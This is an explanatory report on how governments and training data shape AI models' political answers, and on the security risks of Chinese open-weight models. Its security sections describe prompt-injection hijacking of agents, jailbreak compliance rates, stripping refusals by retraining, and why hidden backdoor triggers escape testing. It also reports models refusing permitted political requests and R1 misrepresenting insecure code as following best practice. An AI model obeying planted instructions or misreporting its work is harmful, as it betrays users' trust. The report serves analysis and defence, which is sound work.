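The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings. The rarity of these mentions only partly explains why the covert chatbot had less effect than the open conversation. Among people who received a covert argument because of the instructions, the estimated effect was still about a fifth as large. The covert mentions were short, typically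 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users also became slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving paid for the study.

For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Oxford, UK AISI and other institutions had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discuss it by text and rate it again. In the first experiment, AI models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. In a separate experiment, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence for every £1 people could give, compared with less than 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

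The AI's advantage came largely from writing more and faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Its effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later.

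The two sets of results are compatible. One measures the effect of a conversation that people were paid to have, while the other also accounts for how rarely people have such conversations. Together they suggest that a company that secretly told its chatbot to promote Beijing's views in unrelated chats would gain little and risk alienating its users.

The slant in Chinese models mostly appears when someone asks about Taiwan, Xinjiang or another sensitive subject. Such questions are probably uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data showing that about 6% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues of any kind. But the people who ask these questions may know little about the subject and want only a factual explanation. Pan and Xu expect refusals and false answers to harm these users most.

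People may also have trouble noticing a false answer. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that people could hardly tell when their conversation partner was making things up. Neither experiment tested omissions. Someone who asks for a history of modern China and gets one that omits the Tiananmen killings may hold the same opinions as before, in which case a survey of attitudes would record no effect.

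## State influence on models built outside China

A company that wants to avoid Beijing's content rules can buy an American or European model, whose developer never had to satisfy the CAC. Governments can still affect such a model. Text that a state has written or censored can end up in the training data of any developer that uses the web, and a developer's own government can press the developer to change the model or the terms of sale.

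### Chinese state media in American models

*State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026 by Waight, Yang and colleagues, tests whether Chinese state media has influenced American models through their training data. It reports six linked studies. The team had two collections of state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles based on central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

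The researchers first searched for this material in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared extensive wording with the state articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so other websites had apparently copied most of the text.

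Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that state-produced news was 41 times as common in this kind of data as Chinese Wikipedia. That figure exaggerates the difference, because the researchers counted copies of state articles anywhere on the web but only Wikipedia's own pages. When they also searched for text that overlapped with Wikipedia, the ratio was 12 to 1.

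OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training data secret, so the researchers looked for signs of memorization. They took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state articles, gave five commercial models the first half of each, and checked whether the models could supply the rest. The models produced a near copy 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models had therefore probably seen the wording in training, but a model can complete a slogan without favoring the government in its other answers.

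The third study was an experiment on Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model with very little Chinese text in its training data. The researchers further pretrained copies of the model, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: state-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary web text. They then gave every copy the same post-training in English. An OpenAI model compared each copy's answers with the original Llama's on 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese.

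After 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the answer more favorable to the Chinese government nearly 80% of the time. This is a relative measure, not the share of answers that praised Beijing, and it would have been about 50% if the articles had made no difference. The other two sets of documents also made the answers more favorable, but by less. After 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news described China as a democracy, while the one trained on ordinary web text still called it autocratic.

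This is the only one of the six studies that changed a model's training data, so it provides the best evidence of cause and effect. It shows that state-scripted text can produce a slant, and the result held when the team repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1. But the effect may not be the same size in commercial models. The scripted articles were added at the end of pretraining, when new text tends to have more influence, and Llama 2 had been trained on little other Chinese text that might have offset them.

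### Different answers in different languages

If Chinese state media affects commercial models, the models should favor Beijing more when answering in Chinese than in English. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine human assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese question as more favorable to China 75% of the time. On questions that were not about China, the figure was 53%, close to chance. AI judges found the same pattern in GPT-4o (84%), Claude Opus (88%) and Claude Sonnet (69%), and it also appeared with questions from real users.

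This comparison shows that changing the language changes the answer, but the reason is inferred. People who write in Chinese may view China more favorably for reasons unrelated to the state. Censorship may also matter more than scripted news.

The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The researchers asked about 134 questions on each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the local-language answers tended to favor its government. This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. However, the pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so these languages do not simply produce more favorable answers about every government.

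The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, and companies had retired most of them by the time the paper came out. The team therefore repeated several studies on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *Model Audit*, every model still gave more favorable answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions. *Cross-National Audit* again found the link with press freedom. It excluded questions that a model refused to answer, which removed a third of DeepSeek V4 Pro's responses but only 2.5% of GPT-5.5's.

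*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models reproduced more state phrases than older ones, but part of the increase may come from changes in the test. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment, counted a match anywhere in the answer, and allowed answers up to four times as long, which gave more chances for a match.

The slant in American models is also much smaller than in DeepSeek's. In the original paper, DeepSeek R1 gave a more favorable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99% of questions. *Cross-Model Audit* compared nine newer models and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 40 times the average odds of giving the answer more favorable to China, which means it would do so in about 98% of comparisons with an average model. It strongly favored China in English too, so a test that only compared its answers in different languages would understate its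 slant.

The researchers have no evidence that any government set out to influence language models in this way, though they expect governments to try. State media may also reach chatbot users through web search. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that many Western newspapers charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers, while state media is free, so chatbots often cite it.

None of these studies tested a European model, but European developers also train on web text, so their models probably have the same problem. In Ko's test on Taiwan's sovereignty, the French model Mistral Large 3 did worse than one of the Chinese models.

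### Refusals to criticize foreign governments

A model can also restrict political speech by declining to help with it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) examined this in ten models from six companies, including one model from Meta. The board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, and Meta funds it through an independent trust.

In March 2026 the board asked each model, in English and from Australia, to write a protest flyer or a mocking limerick about a leader, office or government. Five of the places penalize such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). On average the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive countries and 14% of those about the freer ones. The average conceals large differences:

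| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

By this measure, some American models had as large a gap as DeepSeek's, but their opinions were very different. The board also asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a leader had done a good job or deserved support. DeepSeek V3.2 gave the favorable answer about China all 60 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3% of the 31 answers where it gave an opinion, and Grok 4 Fast in 2% of 60.

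The board could not determine why the models refused. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, but models' explanations of their own refusals are unreliable. Risk to users may be part of the reason. Of the answers that advised against protesting, 57% mentioned risk when the country was restrictive, compared with 12% when it was freer. The flyer request described a protest in the country concerned, which could suggest that the user was there and in danger. National law cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against Turkey's president.

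Taiwan had the highest refusal rate of the freer places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, but only 7.5% of those about the other four. The board's table on Taiwan seems to mix up some other models, because it lists Gemini 3 Flash as refusing a quarter of requests, while according to the text that model never refused. Swapping the Gemini and DeepSeek V3.2 figures removes the contradiction and would mean that DeepSeek refused a quarter of requests about Taiwan.

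These results do not show that Beijing has pressured American developers, a point Osmonbekov (2026) makes about both the board's report and the Nature paper in *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship*. But someone in Brisbane who wants a flyer about Xi Jinping gets the same result whatever the cause.

### Washington's demands for neutral AI

The US government also tries to influence what models say. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, though national security systems can get exceptions, according to ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*.

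The order applies only to federal purchases, and it says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how private models work (Federal Register, 2025). But the order's idea of neutrality is political, since it calls diversity, equity and inclusion one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies. When President Trump signed it, he urged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology" (Axios, 2025).

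A developer that sells similar models to government agencies and the public has a reason to change them all, because maintaining separate versions costs money. It is unclear whether the order has led any company to do this. Anthropic advertises that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness, but ordinary customers may also want even-handed models.

A newer proposal would go beyond government purchases. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a policy statement about AI companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in factual answers. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) calls the premise speculative and sees a more real problem in the refusals that the Oversight Board found. A rule against hidden distortion could protect consumers, but it could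 also let officials decide which answers count as distorted.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most serious American dispute was over military use of a model. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

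According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree on February 24, 2026. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile because the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential.

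Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued on March 9 and won a temporary order against some of these measures on March 26, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

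Federal courts then reached opposite conclusions. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government had abandoned its main security argument, which was that Anthropic could still access Claude after delivery, and that the government was still discussing work with the company on a new model. She struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one of the two labels.

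On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found no retaliation and accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. That concern is legitimate for a military customer, but it does not explain why the government could not just buy another model, as Anthropic's side argued in Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

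In October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, warning that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

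### How different are the two systems?

The table compares how each government can control a developer.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Officials test a public chatbot's answers before it launches | No general approval of answers; neutrality rules cover federal purchases |
| Penalties | Warnings, suspension of the service, criminal prosecution | Mainly lost government business; Anthropic puts its losses from the label in the billions |
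| Courts | The CCP directs the courts | Judges can overrule the president, and one did |
| Press | Domestic media is censored, and reports of secret pressure mostly come from foreign outlets | News outlets covered the Pentagon talks while they were going on |
| Freedom to refuse | A developer that rejects the content rules cannot offer a public chatbot | Anthropic refused and kept selling to the public |

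One view is that the Chinese and American systems differ in kind. China's rules apply to every public chatbot and include a general ban on harming the nation's image. An American developer may publish a model that insults the president, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a flyer against Trump all five times the Oversight Board asked for one. Anthropic could also explain its refusal in public, sue, and obtain the government's internal memo, while a Chinese developer has no comparable way to resist.

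On the other view, the two governments differ only in degree, because both can threaten a company's business until it cooperates. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, so its resistance may be the exception. The US government also held Anthropic's public criticism against it, citing its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for distrust. Washington can restrict releases too, and in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

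The evidence indicates that China and the United States differ in kind in how they control what a chatbot may tell the public. No American rule resembles the CAC's political tests, and the executive order leaves private customers free to buy any model. The difference is closer to one of degree on military use. An American company can also be a state-aligned developer, and the pressure on Anthropic was an attempt to make it one. It had not succeeded by late November 2026, but the company's protection depends heavily on the courts. If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon will be able to treat a developer's refusal to lift safety limits as a security risk.

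## Security risks in using Chinese models

Companies that use DeepSeek's hosted service send their prompts and files to China. Running the downloaded weights avoids that, and the main concern becomes how the model behaves. It might write unsafe code, for example, or obey instructions that a criminal has hidden in an email.

Beijing is only one possible source of harmful model behavior. The party-state could order a developer to sabotage a model, but a developer could also neglect safety, and criminals can misuse a model that works as intended. The House committees' November 2026 report puts politically triggered code flaws, removable safeguards and hacking ability under a single finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), but each of these needs its own evidence.

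### Data sent to a hosted service

DeepSeek stores users' information on servers in China, according to its privacy policy. The House China Select Committee reported in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (April 2025) that American users' data travels there through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government lists as a Chinese military company. *AI Company DeepSeek Funnels American User Data to Red China* (2025), an article in the conservative magazine The Federalist, quotes the committee as naming China Mobile, a state telecom company that has since invested in DeepSeek. The data reportedly includes chat history, device details and how a person types.

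DeepSeek discloses in its own policy where it stores user data, but the involvement of a state carrier does not show whether officials have read any of it. The committee infers its stronger claim, that DeepSeek passes data to the CCP, from the carrier's involvement and from the duty under Chinese law to assist intelligence work. A firm with trade secrets may reasonably decide that the possibility is enough reason to avoid DeepSeek. In September 2026, the CAC was reportedly examining a suspicion that DeepSeek had also passed users' prompts to Claude. If it did, some customers' text went to an American company as well.

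Airbnb, by contrast, runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. The House committees oppose much of this use, but they said running the models there substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

A hosted service also gives its developer more opportunity for sabotage than downloadable weights do. The developer could give one customer a different model from the one everyone else gets, and outside testers would see only the ordinary one. When the weights are downloadable, the developer has to publish the same file for everybody, and anyone can keep testing it for years.

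### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that a Chinese model's political training can affect security. The American cybersecurity company ran the raw weights of DeepSeek's R1, so the filters on DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks. Before each one, they gave the model a standing instruction saying whom it was writing code for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, which was irrelevant to the task. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instruction, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. A second AI model graded the code. It was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code when checked against a person's grades for 85 responses.

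When the instruction included no added details, 19% of R1's responses contained vulnerable code. When it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, though the two figures give 43%. R1 gave 250 responses to each version of the instruction, so the increase amounts to about 20 more flawed responses.

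A difference of that size could arise by chance somewhere among 121 versions, and CrowdStrike does not say whether it adjusted for making so many comparisons. But the significant increases included instructions that mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and chance would be no more likely to produce increases for those subjects than for others. CrowdStrike published no figures for how the same words affected code from Western models, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to DeepSeek.

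R1's refusals are easier to interpret. It declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases R1 wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning, then answered only that it could not help. Since there was no filter, the refusals must have come from the weights.

When CrowdStrike asked R1 for code to handle payments for a financial institution in Tibet, the model produced invalid code with passwords or similar secrets written directly into it, along with a claim that it followed PayPal's best practices. When asked for a website for a Uyghur community, R1 built a working site whose administration page was open to anyone. CrowdStrike repeated that request several times and found severe flaws every time, while a request for a football fan club's website produced milder ones.

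CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests instead that training the model to follow the party line taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association spread to unrelated work. Researchers call such side effects of narrow training emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation, but it explains the crudeness of the flaws better than sabotage does. A saboteur would want mistakes that a programmer might overlook, not one as obvious as a missing login page.

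The effect also appeared, often more strongly, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by distilling R1 into Meta's Llama. Naseh and colleagues had found almost no political censorship in the distilled models. A company that checks a model only for refusals could therefore conclude that the model is politically neutral and still get worse code from it for a Tibetan customer.

For most businesses, R1's baseline rate of vulnerable code matters more than the effect of political wording. Nearly one in five of its responses was vulnerable without any such wording, so a company that used the code without review would have had vulnerabilities whoever its customers were. A smaller Western model did better, but it was also newer, and CrowdStrike found that newer models generally write safer code.

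### Why deliberate sabotage would be hard to find

A developer could build a backdoor into a model so that it behaves harmfully only when it encounters a secret trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a company's name. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it because there are too many possible triggers to try. Three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form 125 trillion sequences, which would take about four years to test at a million per second. A tester who found the trigger would still have to recognize the harmful behavior, which is difficult when it is one subtle flaw in a long program that looks like an honest mistake.

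Inspecting a model's weights does not solve the problem of hidden behavior, because the weights are billions of unlabeled numbers. Researchers traced political training in Qwen2.5, but found it only on the subjects they thought to ask about. Further training may not remove a hidden behavior either, because it corrects what the model does on the training examples, and those might not include the trigger. The developer might not know about the behavior, because an outsider could have planted examples in the web pages used to train the model.

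Neither CrowdStrike's study nor CAISI's main findings on DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 prove that a released Chinese model was deliberately sabotaged. This is weak reassurance, because CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 measured its abilities, its resistance to known kinds of attack and its refusals, and all of these tests could have missed a secret trigger.

The Chinese military's interest in these models is weak evidence that it has altered them. According to an IANS report on the House committees' findings, a July 2026 tender for a Chinese army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and another military project called for models from four Chinese developers. The army's use of a model that anyone can download does not show that the army has altered the copies other people download.

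The user's set-up also limits what a hidden behavior can do. A model that sorts customer complaints on a machine with no internet connection cannot send them anywhere, however it was trained. The same model acting as an agent with access to email and company files could do serious harm, either through a hidden behavior or because someone else takes control of it.

### Hijacked agents and overridden refusals

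Agent hijacking works because a model reads instructions and ordinary material as one stream of text. If someone asks an agent to summarize their email and one message contains an order to forward their passwords, the agent may follow it. In jailbreaking, the user tricks the model into answering a forbidden request by wording it a certain way. Hijacking mainly harms the person or company running the model, while jailbreaking mainly harms other people.

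In September 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models much more vulnerable than American ones to hijacking and jailbreaking. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

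These results are evidence of neglect rather than sabotage. Beijing would gain little by ordering the weaknesses, because any criminal could exploit them, including against the many Chinese companies and government offices that use DeepSeek.

The results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July 2026 show that a Chinese developer can do better. For its hijacking test, CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of them worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that repeatedly generated new attacks. The model withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task.

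GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It turned down most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack when CAISI didn't say the purpose was malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI scored the answers for willingness and detail but did not check whether they were correct.

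The comparison favors the American models in one respect. CAISI tested them as the public gets them, including extra software that some developers use to detect dangerous requests. It ran GLM-5.2 from the bare weights, without any filter that Z.ai may use on its own service, and warned that testing that service might give different results. The comparison is still realistic for a company that downloads GLM-5.2, because the download is just the bare weights.

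A determined attacker could remove most of an open-weight model's refusals by retraining it, without needing a jailbreak. Bot Mutiny reported that, according to the House committees, retraining cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. Refusals in an open-weight model therefore deter casual misuse but not a criminal group with a modest budget. Resistance to hijacking is more durable, because the company running the model has a strong incentive to keep it.

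### The September 2026 advisory

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can copy the original model's abilities without its safety measures. For example, if a Chinese lab trained a model on Claude's answers to programming questions, that model would not automatically learn to refuse the requests Claude refuses.

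On September 8, 2026, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They call this the core of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

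The alleged methods include pools of fraudulent accounts and gray-market resellers, called transfer stations, that hide where requests come from. Some prompts asked a model to write out the reasoning behind an answer, because a student model learns more from the reasoning than from the answer alone. One firm redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies the firm as MiniMax, but Paganini's *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as Moonshot.

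The details support a charge of organized copying better than they support some of the claims about particular models. According to SecureWorld, the advisory links DeepSeek's campaign to R1 and V3 and lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied. GPT-5 came out seven months after R1, so DeepSeek can only have used its answers in later models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

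The advisory is mainly about harm to American AI companies, not to users of Chinese models. It also offers little evidence of sabotage directed by the state. The agencies wrote that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld noted that they presented no direct evidence that the state directed it.

A hosted service from any country can mislead its customers. The agencies, for example, advise American developers to give suspected copiers subtly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web pointed out that ordinary customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers and have no way to know.

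### Misuse by criminals

In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, called these the first known attacks by AI agents on the financial sector. By mid-October the attacks had hit 16 financial firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records, according to Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*.

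The House committees presented the attacks as an early warning about Chinese AI, but CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used both Chinese and American tools. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese program that looks for weaknesses in computer systems, with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6, and also worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. CrowdStrike thought the attacker might be a Chinese speaker who wanted money (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). This suggests a criminal using whatever worked rather than a state operation. The targets were also poorly defended, since regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed.

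Chinese models matter to this kind of crime mainly because they are the strongest that anyone can download. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee cite a September 2026 report by an American developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release in April, and in July Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was still far behind it.

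### Risks that American open models share

CAISI's warning about removable safeguards applies to every model that users run themselves, including American open-weight models such as Amazon's Ergo. The House committees want the United States to build open models that can compete with China's. If those models were as good at hacking as China's, they would be just as useful to criminals.

It is less clear whether American open models resist hijacking better than Chinese ones. CAISI's 2025 tests included one American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. But the headline comparisons group American models together, so they do not show how much of DeepSeek's disadvantage came from being Chinese and how much from being open.

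Chinese and American models could both contain hidden behavior, and buyers can rarely check for it because few developers in either country publish their training data. But a Chinese developer would find it very hard to refuse a security agency's secret demand to add it, while an American developer could go to court, as Anthropic did over military use. This is a good reason for a defense ministry or a power company to trust Chinese models less, even without a proven case of sabotage.

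Developers in both countries could reduce criminal misuse by limiting a model's capabilities, as Moonshot did with the hacking ability of its upgraded Kimi model. An attacker who removed such a model's refusals would still have to train the missing skills back in.

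## How cheap open models spread and what leverage they give

Many businesses choose Chinese open-weight models despite these security risks. Even the Republican chairmen investigating the practice acknowledge that these models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more customization. They wrote this in a July 2026 letter to the delivery company DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

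### Why companies choose them

Executives mention price most often as their reason for choosing Chinese models. According to Fortune (2026), DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang said in July that a Moonshot model was better and cheaper. The Wire China (2025) reported that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, favored Alibaba's Qwen over ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap".

The newsletter Memorandum reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro costs several times less than Claude Sonnet, a mid-priced Anthropic model. ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* gives a looser estimate that open models save heavy users 80% to 90% compared with GPT-4 or Claude. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and American developers have cut their prices too. Quartz (2026) reports that DoorDash's AI lab found Anthropic's Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 both cheaper and better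 than the Anthropic models it had used before.

Free weights can still be expensive to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, many of them in 896 sections called experts, and it uses only 16 experts at a time, as 李 (2026) reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. This greatly reduces computation, but the machines still have to hold every parameter in memory. At one byte each, the parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes and require many AI chips. A hosting company can share that expense among thousands of customers, while a small firm cannot. Some Chinese models are also not cheap to use. By July, K3's developer, Moonshot, was facing questions about whether it could sustain the model's high price.

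Companies also value the freedom to modify a model, since customers cannot edit the weights of a closed one. Airbnb, for example, trained a version of Qwen further to summarize support calls. Work like this rarely needs the best model, so a three-month lag behind the frontier hardly matters to such customers. Airbnb's CEO, Brian Chesky, said that the company had OpenAI's latest models but seldom used them in production, because others were faster and cheaper.

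### What the adoption figures count

The market share of Chinese models ranges from dominant to negligible, depending on the measure. According to Bot Mutiny, the House committees put Chinese models' share of downloads from the leading open-model repository at 41% over the preceding year. But downloads don't measure how much a model is used. A student who tries a model once adds to the total, as does a company's software each night it fetches the same file, while Airbnb could serve all its guests from a single copy.

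Counts of derived models better indicate which models people build on. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cited more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen by the end of 2025. That count includes experiments that nobody uses as well as products, and it omits models whose makers don't disclose that they are based on Qwen.

OpenRouter, the service that forwards developers' requests to hosting companies, can measure actual use. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Chinese models overtook American ones there in February 2026 and by July were processing more than four times as many tokens. Memorandum gives Chinese open models a much smaller share, nearly 30% of queries in some weeks. The figures may cover different months, and one counts tokens while the other counts queries. A coding agent can read hundreds of pages to answer one query, so it adds far more to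 the token count than to the query count. OpenRouter also makes it easy to compare prices, which probably attracts people looking for cheap models. Its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run a model themselves.

The figure for start-ups is the least reliable. The News International repeats estimates that around 80% of US AI start-ups use Chinese open models. Memorandum reports a narrower claim by Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, that about 80% of start-ups pitching with open-weight models are probably using Chinese ones. If a quarter of all start-ups used open-weight models, his estimate would mean that about 20% of all start-ups used Chinese ones. His estimate is also one investor's impression rather than a survey result.

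The public still mostly visits American chatbots. RAND (2026) estimated that US models received about 93% of the nearly 8.2 billion visits to major language-model sites in August 2025. That estimate is more than a year old and excludes people who use a Chinese model inside another company's product. Chinese models have spread mainly among developers, whose customers are less likely than chatbot visitors to notice which model they are using.

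### The House investigation

The House Select Committee on China and the House Committee on Homeland Security spent seven months investigating this hidden use. In April 2026 they wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and in July they wrote to DoorDash. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers, security executives and researchers. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), their questions included how Chinese developers trained the models, whether those developers had copied American models, and whether US companies had an affordable alternative.

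The chairmen had reached some of their conclusions before they saw the evidence. In the April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) already described the open releases as a redistribution of "stolen capabilities". The chairmen also consulted American developers that compete with Chinese models. But the three companies supplied most of the facts about themselves, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese technology.

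Airbnb uses Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another version summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. According to Cheng, Airbnb had told CNBC that its use of Chinese models was "limited" and that its AI work ran mainly on American ones. That use may be limited more in the number of tasks than in the amount of work.

DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The threshold is low, since 25 families at the minimum would cost only $125,000. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer anything, so their use of Chinese models would not appear in spending figures at all, as IANS pointed out.

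Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base. Bot Mutiny, which read about 20 of the report's 50 pages, found no allegation in those pages that any of the three companies had broken the law.

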